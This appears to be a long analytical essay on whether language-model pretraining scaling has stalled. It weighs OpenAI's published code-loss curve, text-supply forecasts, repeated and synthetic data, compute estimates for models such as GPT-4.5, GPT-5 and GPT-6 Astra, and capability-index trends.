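Other sceptics in 2026 worry about the kind of data available. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that existing datasets barely cover most economically valuable skills, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. In this version of the text claim, there may be plenty of text, but too little of it is useful. Ho's new business sells datasets, so he has a stake in the argument.

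Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running study of AI found scaling to be "hitting limits". That phrase fits any of the five claims, which is why it spreads so easily.

### What the developers claim

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited better pretraining as well as post-training, and said he saw no walls ahead. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that scaling would probably continue, though nobody had a theoretical explanation for why it worked. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, posted that "pre-training isn't dead".

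These people know the internal results, which is a reason to listen to them. But their companies need investors to pay for enormous data centres, so a chief executive who thought the money was wasted would be unlikely to say so. Most of the statements are also too general to test. Someone who says "no walls in sight" could be denying the loss claim or the ability claim, or could just mean that the next model is good.

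In late 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, which suggests he didn't think progress had stalled, but he was talking about AI as a whole rather than pretraining. Anthropic has published no loss figures. It recently went public, and Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that securities law may make it risky for the company to release any before mid-December.

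OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited the company's new flagship model to large efforts in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but such a claim would be expected in an advertisement. OpenAI later published some numbers in November.

### The loss curve OpenAI published

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss (which it calls log-perplexity) of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that was held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are lower than those in the formula.

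| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing new mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Microsoft measured MAI-2 on the same code with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) as OpenAI's model, so the results are directly comparable. MAI-2's result was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

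The curve does contain a long flat stretch. Mowshowitz reads little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, apart from a better result for GPT-4.5. Loss falls steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Anyone who had seen this plot at the end of 2025, only months before that drop, might well have wrongly concluded that pretraining was exhausted.

The flat stretch doesn't show that the law failed even temporarily, because the horizontal axis is time, not compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and a company that doesn't increase its compute shouldn't expect scaling to lower its loss.

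Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as confirmation of his year-old claim that pretraining kept improving while reinforcement learning got the attention. He is an independent researcher and has no model to sell. He would also like to see the same plot against training FLOP, which is the crucial missing piece. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without saying how much came from each. If better methods account for most of the acceleration, pretraining is still improving but the curve is weak evidence about scaling. OpenAI also reports only the losses it achieved, not the ones it forecast.

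An outsider also can't work back from the losses to the compute, because nobody knows the floor for this code. If the floor is 0.5, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 cut the reducible loss from 0.41 to 0.26, which would take about 13 times the compute under the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues found for ordinary text. If the floor is 0.7, the reducible loss fell from 0.21 to 0.06, which would take about 1,100 times the compute under the same exponents. So OpenAI could have done better than the law predicts or far worse, depending on how much compute it used.

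Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near the floor but thinks smaller gains will then bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but his view also means that a future flattening could count as success, so it would help if OpenAI estimated the floor before reaching it.

Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that packs 5% more code into each token raises the loss by about 5%, for example from GPT-4's 0.91 to about 0.96, even if the model predicts the code equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the models may have improved during part of the flat stretch. The tokenizer change can't easily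 explain the fall in 2026, which came long afterwards.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests reporting bits per byte in future:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Dividing by the length of the tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the training mix. A model with a larger share of code in its training text will predict code better, even with the same parameters and compute. OpenAI says its code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. A second curve on ordinary prose would help show how much of the recent fall is specific to code.

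Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would give companies a reason to publish losses that make their models look less capable than they are, so a plateau in those losses would be weak evidence that scaling is exhausted. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would catch that trick, but companies could use subtler ones.

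### Whether lower loss still brings better abilities

OpenAI links each level of loss to new abilities: fluent conversation at 0.99, useful chain-of-thought reasoning at 0.91, and advanced cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki says that a model at about 0.76 began solving problems the company had been posing for more than a year. He admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

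This is weaker evidence against the ability claim than it seems. Mowshowitz objects that everything about these models has been improving at once, so the correlation doesn't show that lower loss caused the gains in mathematics. Google DeepMind researchers also caution that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

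The earlier part of OpenAI's curve shows that the two can be only loosely connected. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites a combined benchmark score on which GPT-4 got 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 got 69. Base-model loss hardly moved over roughly the same period, so nearly all of that gain must have come from something else, such as post-training and run-time reasoning. New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times all asked in August 2025 whether GPT-5 meant that AI progress was slowing. GPT-5 had less pretraining compute than its predecessor, so it was the wrong model for judging pretraining, whatever it showed about AI progress overall.

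Controlled experiments on small models link lower loss to better benchmark results. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) chose their training recipes by loss alone and looked at benchmarks only at the end. Models with lower loss also made fewer errors on three easy tests of science and common sense. The best combination of models beat the best single model trained in the standard way by 9% on average. Each model had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that the link holds for frontier models.

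Large models' scores on a benchmark can stop rising because the models already answer nearly every question correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that people have mistaken this saturation for the end of scaling, since larger models still recall more obscure facts than smaller ones. This is one clear exception to the ability claim, although most customers don't pay for recall of facts such as the years museums were founded.

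A narrower version of the claim, which is harder to dismiss, is that new models are getting better at programming and mathematics while their language and simple logic stagnate or decline. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher quoted by The Decoder, suggests this with only about 40% confidence. He also blames reinforcement learning for favouring tasks with clear rewards, so even if he is right, pretraining may not be the cause.

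### How much text is left

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known forecasts of when text would run out. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to be used up before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, estimating the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expecting models to be trained on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

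Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while compute for pretraining grows fourfold. When compute is split optimally between model size and training data, four times the compute requires about twice the tokens. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If that number doubled every year or so, it would reach 300 trillion in about four and a half years, towards the end of 2028.

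At Chinchilla's ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters and a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the old trend, about a twenty-seventh of that. So a shortage of text wasn't what kept GPT-5 below the trend, at least if OpenAI could collect most of the public stock and follow Chinchilla. Overtrained models would run out of text with much less compute. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need 98 trillion tokens, almost all of the text at the low end of the range, but its run would be less than a fifteenth the size of that GPT-5 run.

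A developer that reached the data limit could still improve its models by adding parameters, which shrinks the size penalty, but with D fixed the data penalty would stay the same. The data penalty is about 0.032 for Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and would be about 0.011 for 300 trillion. Most of the reducible loss would already be gone at 300 trillion tokens, if the formula holds that far outside the range of the data it was fitted to.

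Developers can also get more from the same amount of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, switching to the newer datasets helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. This suggests that the quality of the text has improved a great deal, even though its quantity has hardly grown.

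It isn't clear how much of that carries over to large models. A Chinchilla-style run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, so its developer can keep only the best text. A developer who needs 50 trillion tokens can't be as selective. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites earlier research that also found that the benefit of filtering depends on the compute budget. Patel and Han also measured progress with ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different datasets. They say using benchmarks added noise.

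### Repeating text and generating more of it

A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text several times. In an influential scaling law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), every repetition helps, though less each time. But Kim and colleagues found that loss on new text rose after enough repetitions, because the models were memorizing the training text. They had trained the models on just 200 million tokens of web text, to imitate a future with plenty of compute but too little text. Making the models larger didn't help much either, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

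They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorization harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with size again:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is in billions. The 3.43 is the loss an infinitely large model would reach with this recipe and this much text. The standard recipe's best loss is 3.75.

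Combining models lowered the loss further. The team trained several models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the text, then averaged their scores for each next token. Three 300-million-parameter models together had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

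No one can train infinitely many models, so the 5.17 figure is extrapolated from several fitted curves. The best combination the team actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth having 3.75 times as much text. By rough arithmetic, training them took ten thousand times the compute of a Chinchilla-sized model that reads the text once, but there is no other way to get that gain once the text has run out.

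If a fivefold gain held at the frontier, it would postpone the text limit by about two and a half years at the growth rate above. The team tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar gain each time. Llama 3's training text was more than nine thousand times longer, so it is very uncertain whether the gain would hold at that scale.

Synthetic text is the other way to stretch the supply. Training models on their own output can make them worse, but Kim and colleagues avoided this by mixing generated text with the original. They had eight combined models write new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. It kept 83% of the improvement at an eighth of the size. Even a single model could train another of the same size to outperform its teacher, even though the student learned nothing that wasn't in the original text. One explanation is that the student starts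 from different random parameters and so learns some patterns its teacher didn't, which makes the pair work a bit like a small combination of models.

In a more practical test, the team continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. A combination of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, because running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one.

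These results weaken the text claim without refuting it. They show that the amount of text isn't a hard limit. Refuting the claim would take a frontier-sized run that matches its forecast despite being trained mostly on repeated or generated text. Researchers are still working out how useful such tokens are compared with fresh ones, in papers as recent as *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* and *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, both from October 2026.

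### Costs and competing uses of compute

The cost and spending claims are about business decisions, so loss curves can't show whether they're true. The claims described 2024 and 2025 quite well. Anthropic charged five times as much for its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, as for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet the company reported that Sonnet did better on a number of benchmarks. As Understanding AI observed, a company that can transfer most of a large model's abilities to a small one has little reason to sell the large one.

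Transformer's article of October 2025 attributed the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models, such as longer reasoning. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months, while the company also had to serve its customers and run experiments. He called tying up that much compute "pretty irresponsible". To release a model trained with a hundred times more compute every two years, a company has to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year. A release every three years would require almost fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible.

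A developer that holds back because of a temporary chip shortage doesn't quite fit the spending claim, since it may want to pretrain a larger model and have to wait for the data centre. If developers still kept their pretraining runs small after new capacity arrived, the spending claim would look much stronger.

Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's falling losses and its remarks about compute investments fit that forecast, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without a compute figure for GPT-6.

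The spending claim could still come true for a different reason. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Developers might then reasonably neglect pretraining for a while, even if the scaling law still held.

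## What happened when developers trained with more compute

A disappointing model is evidence against pretraining scaling only if its developer pretrained it with more compute than the models people compare it with. Developers of closed models rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, and some of their estimates can't be used to test whether scaling works.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

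If a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, the 6ND rule is enough to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI used those counts to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

For GPT-4, outsiders have only secondhand reports about the hardware. Transformer gives SemiAnalysis' figures, which come from leaked data: about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI puts the utilisation of large training runs, meaning the share of peak speed they actually reach, at 30% to 50%. With 90 days and 30%, the calculation is

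25,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 312 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With 100 days and 50%, it gives 3.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ falls inside this range. The range is narrow, but it assumes the leak is accurate. If OpenAI used twice as many chips, the true figure would be twice as high.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known by treating it as unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true compute.

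These figures are from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Training compute, in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Reported chips and training time |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | xAI's statements, chips and training time |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Benchmark scores |
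| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | Guess from other Claude models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | xAI's statements, chips and training time |

We can't use the figure for GPT-4.5 to judge whether scaling worked, because the method assumes that more compute raises scores at the usual rate. If OpenAI had used ten times GPT-4's compute and scores had barely improved, we would wrongly infer that the training run was small.

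The best-supported large compute estimates are for xAI's models. Epoch AI rates its Grok 3 figure as high-precision, and has since put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some people credit xAI with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a claim Transformer calls dubious. Grok 4 is some evidence that compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model up to then, yet it didn't seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result while its rivals invested in better algorithms.

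If Lohn is right, Grok 4 shows that a lot of compute doesn't make up for a weaker recipe, but not that xAI would have done as well with less compute. Comparing Grok 3 with Grok 2 would be more informative, since both are from xAI and Grok 3 used fifteen times the compute, but xAI presumably changed its recipe between them too.

There seems to be no published compute estimate for any leading closed model of 2026. Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, and the leading models now all reason. Such estimates would also be too high for recent models, because better training methods mean a recent model can reach a given score with less compute than the older models used to fit the estimate.

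### GPT-4.5 as the nearest thing to a test

OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as an example of what more pretraining can do. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) calls it OpenAI's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" but gives no compute figure.

The usual claim that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute has decent support, but it isn't an official measurement. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips because no single one was big enough. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores. ZenML, a software company that summarised the same OpenAI discussion, adds that preparation began about two years before the run and that the goal was a model "10x smarter" than GPT-4, which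 nobody has a way to measure.

GPT-4.5 is a better test of pretraining scaling than most releases. It doesn't reason before it answers, so longer reasoning can't explain its scores, and its post-training used methods similar to those for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI compared it with. But it doesn't isolate the effect of more compute, because OpenAI also credits changes to the architecture and optimisation, and a new technique that trains larger models on data from smaller ones.

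The table gives some of the scores OpenAI published. It includes o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI trained to reason.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (academic subjects in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
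| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests. Its gain on SimpleQA is the kind expected from a much larger model, since recall of obscure facts rises with parameter count. Its right and wrong answers on SimpleQA add up to 99.6%, so it attempted nearly every question, as GPT-4o did, and the gain didn't come from being more selective about which questions to answer.

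Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* points out that the two improvements OpenAI advertised, fewer made-up facts and more emotional intelligence, are hard to judge by trying the model out. Few people ask a new chatbot enough factual questions to notice that it makes up fewer answers. This may partly explain why GPT-4.5 did so badly in Karpathy's poll.

GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Fortune (2025) put at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep the model in its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. In April 2025 it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API that July, because the new GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. Chips were also scarce. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Altman had said the company was "out of GPUs". OpenAI therefore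 couldn't use the chips serving GPT-4.5 for other work.

### Two readings of GPT-4.5

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, presented GPT-4.5 as an answer to people who doubted that larger models would keep getting better. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* takes its title from his remark. He was promoting the model on its launch day, but others reached a similar view using public data.

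tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. Because they are so close in time, tmychow assumed that Meta's methods hardly improved between them, so differences in their scores mostly reflect compute. Extending that trend from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute gives an expected score, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat it.

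There are two problems with this. In Ho and colleagues' data, the Llama 3.1 models gained unusually little from extra compute, so a trend based on that generation may be easy to beat. GPT-4.5 also benefited from almost two years of improvements in methods, as well as from more compute.

Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows a rough check of both. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gain of 0.49. At the rates they found, ten times the compute adds 0.28 points in the Llama 3.1 family and 0.46 in the Llama 2 family. So GPT-4.5 improved by more than compute alone would predict, even at the Llama 2 rate.

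Better methods added about 0.3 points a year among leading models. At the average rate of gain from compute, tenfold compute and nearly two years of better methods should have added about 0.96 points, but GPT-4.5 gained half that. Part of the shortfall is probably because GPT-4.5 lacked reasoning training, which raises scores on these benchmarks. The estimate of progress in methods is also very uncertain, and at the low end of its range there is no shortfall. On this evidence, extra pretraining did improve the model, but we can't say whether it helped as much as expected.

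According to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine learning tools, OpenAI's researchers said in a discussion that lower pretraining loss had improved performance in all areas, while teaching a model to reason better in one domain didn't reliably help in others. They also said that data had replaced compute as the main bottleneck. This is one of the few pieces of evidence from inside a leading developer for the claim that suitable text is running short.

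The argument that returns were poor is mostly about money. OpenAI already had a small model that did better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics, science questions and fixing software faults. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (an informal name for Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and saw this as "a big disaster". Fortune reports that OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-4.5 originally included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which the company deleted within hours without explanation.

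These two readings are compatible. GPT-4.5's scores are evidence against the claim that more pretraining no longer improves abilities, while its price and short time in the API support the claim that, in early 2025, the improvement wasn't worth the expense. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, held both views. In a podcast introduced by Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he expected pretraining to hit diminishing returns in 2025 while reasoning took over. Later that year he wrote that pretraining was only on hold until reasoning could "catch up to log-linear returns", where each further gain takes a multiple of the previous compute. He thought improving reasoning took relatively little compute at the time but would come to need more.

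### Why GPT-5 was the wrong model to judge by

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and disappointed many people who had expected another jump like GPT-4. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford summed up the view of testers he trusted as "meh". One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no improvement in mathematical work. The faulty model switch on launch day can't explain considered opinions like his.

Disappointment with GPT-5 is very weak evidence about pretraining, because GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The exact numbers are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers the reduction very likely and suggests why OpenAI chose it in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

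According to Epoch AI, developers used to train with about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, typically. Around September 2024, they found reasoning techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, so tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling the post-training.

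Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. The same performance would then cost $20 million plus $2 million. The estimate relies on limited data and varies by benchmark, but even a threefold saving would have been hard to turn down.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. This kind of post-training takes a lot of specially made training material and many experiments, which run more slowly on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI doubts this mattered as much as the lack of time, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

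Scaling post-training couldn't stay cheaper than scaling pretraining for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from a hundredth of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would take as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted that training compute would rise again, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5.

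The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 covers only the final training run. Developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. It's also unclear how to count a large model that writes training text for a smaller one. Claude 3.5 Opus would be an example if, as SemiAnalysis reported, Anthropic used the unreleased model to help train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Dario Amodei, quoted in Epoch AI's list, said that Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

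GPT-5 was also a bigger improvement than it seemed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both major leaps over the previous generation on benchmarks, and attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases. Many people who used GPT-5 in August 2025 had been using o3, which was four months old, rather than GPT-4, which was twenty-nine months old. If progress had been even, they would have seen about a seventh of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

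Across the industry, new leading models began to arrive faster, though each was a smaller improvement on the last. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, for about a year. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks.

### What is known about the models of 2026

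Among developers, OpenAI has made the most specific statements about its 2026 models. In April, its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the model that became GPT-5.5, as "a new base" and "a new pretrain" with perhaps two years of research behind it (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He also mentioned "big model smell" when describing what users would notice, which suggests a larger model, but he gave no number.

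The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* goes further than Brockman did. If its title is right, OpenAI built every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 on older pretraining, and a year of steady releases came almost entirely from other kinds of training. But the article doesn't attribute the claim to OpenAI, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the company's loss curve, which falls steeply starting with GPT-5.3. OpenAI may have continued pretraining an existing base model instead of starting from scratch.

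The same article reports that GPT-5.5 generates tokens as fast as GPT-5.4 and costs more per token. Neither fact establishes whether the model is larger, since newer chips can run a larger model at the same speed and OpenAI can charge what customers will pay.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). This is good evidence that Astra took more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI had predicted. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's parameter count. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pretrain and how large it was, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals.

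Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were from the company's Grace Blackwell generation. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives his figure as 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, which would make 7.2 million GPUs in total, so Brockman's count of individual GPUs is much more plausible.

Estimating compute from the number of chips also requires the training time, which OpenAI hasn't given. A chip of this generation can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format commonly used for training. If 100,000 of them ran for one month at 30% utilisation, they would do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six months at 50% would give about 2 × 10²⁷. So Astra's training could have used anywhere from about as much compute as GPT-4.5's to ten times as much, or more if OpenAI used a faster, less precise number format.

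This range is too wide to test You's forecast, which Transformer reported in 2025, that nobody would do a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Even an exact total wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI hasn't said how it split the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A developer could do its largest training run ever by adding a lot of reinforcement learning to a base model it already had. Astra's training data runs to April 2026, so OpenAI added recent text at some stage, but it may not have started a new base model.

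Some claims about Astra's training are guesses. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects remarks about the model, quotes Altman as saying on 12 March 2026 that OpenAI was training what he thought would be the best model in the world at its first site in Abilene, Texas. The page labels this model as probably GPT-6, but GPT-5.5 came out soon afterwards, and Altman could have meant that instead.

Google and Anthropic have disclosed less. Google's Oriol Vinyals credited better pretraining for Gemini 3's improvement, but "better" could mean more compute, cleaner text or an improved architecture. Anthropic hasn't published the size or training compute of Claude Mythos Preview. People who attribute its abilities to a huge pretraining run may be right, but they are inferring the run from the abilities, so they can't use the model as evidence that huge runs work.

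### What a steady capabilities index can show

GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best available model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress has not slowed.

At 16 points a year, a new leader that arrives seven weeks after the last one is only about 2 points better. This progress looks like small steps to someone who tries every release and like a leap to someone who skips a year, so how large the improvement seems is not evidence about pretraining.

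The index is evidence against the broadest version of "scaling is over", in which AI progress as a whole has stalled. But it scores finished models, so it can't show how much of the progress came from pretraining. Suppose pretraining contributed 10 of the 16 points one year and 4 the next, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning contributed 6 and then 12. The index would rise by 16 points in both years, even though pretraining's contribution had fallen by more than half.

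GPT-5 advanced the index with less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra advanced it with OpenAI's largest run ever. Anyone inferring OpenAI's pretraining budget from the index could well have missed both the cut and the return to larger runs.

Developers' own decisions also help to keep overall progress steady. They put their next chips where they expect the largest improvement, so when one kind of training starts to yield less for the same compute, they move to another. McGrew and Epoch AI both described the shift to reasoning in these terms. We would therefore expect steady overall progress whether pretraining is still working well, has temporarily fallen behind a method that yields more for the same compute, or has reached a limit that other methods are making up for.

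The index also doesn't measure how much compute each gain took. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Progress can look steady on the index, at 16 points a year, even if each year's gain takes five times as much compute as the last.

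## Separating pretraining gains from later training and longer reasoning

Overall progress doesn't prove that more pretraining still helps, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in pretraining, post-training and reasoning time at once. Reports of a shift in spending don't prove the opposite, because they describe how developers used their compute rather than how well pretraining works. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that developers mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining compute "stalled out".

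### Base models and unseen text

The most direct way to isolate pretraining is to compare base models. The tester shows each model a few solved problems followed by an unsolved one, because a base model continues the pattern in its prompt. Post-training can't affect the result, but the developer may have included many worked solutions in the pretraining text.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because a newer training recipe can reach the same score with much less compute, as Alibaba's Qwen3 did. Testing scaling itself requires training both models with the same recipe.

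Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess instead of ordinary text. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, using eleven compute budgets spanning a factor of a thousand. Base models of every size kept improving at chess puzzles as pretraining continued. For a given budget, the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss also gave close to the best puzzle scores. But the largest budget was only about a three-millionth of the compute usually estimated for GPT-4.5.

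Outsiders can run such tests only on open models.

Another option is to measure each model's loss on text written after both models finished training. Neither model can have memorised that text, and measuring the loss in bits per byte makes the results comparable across tokenizers. No one seems to have published this measurement for a series of leading models. The closest published result is OpenAI's loss curve on its own held-out code.

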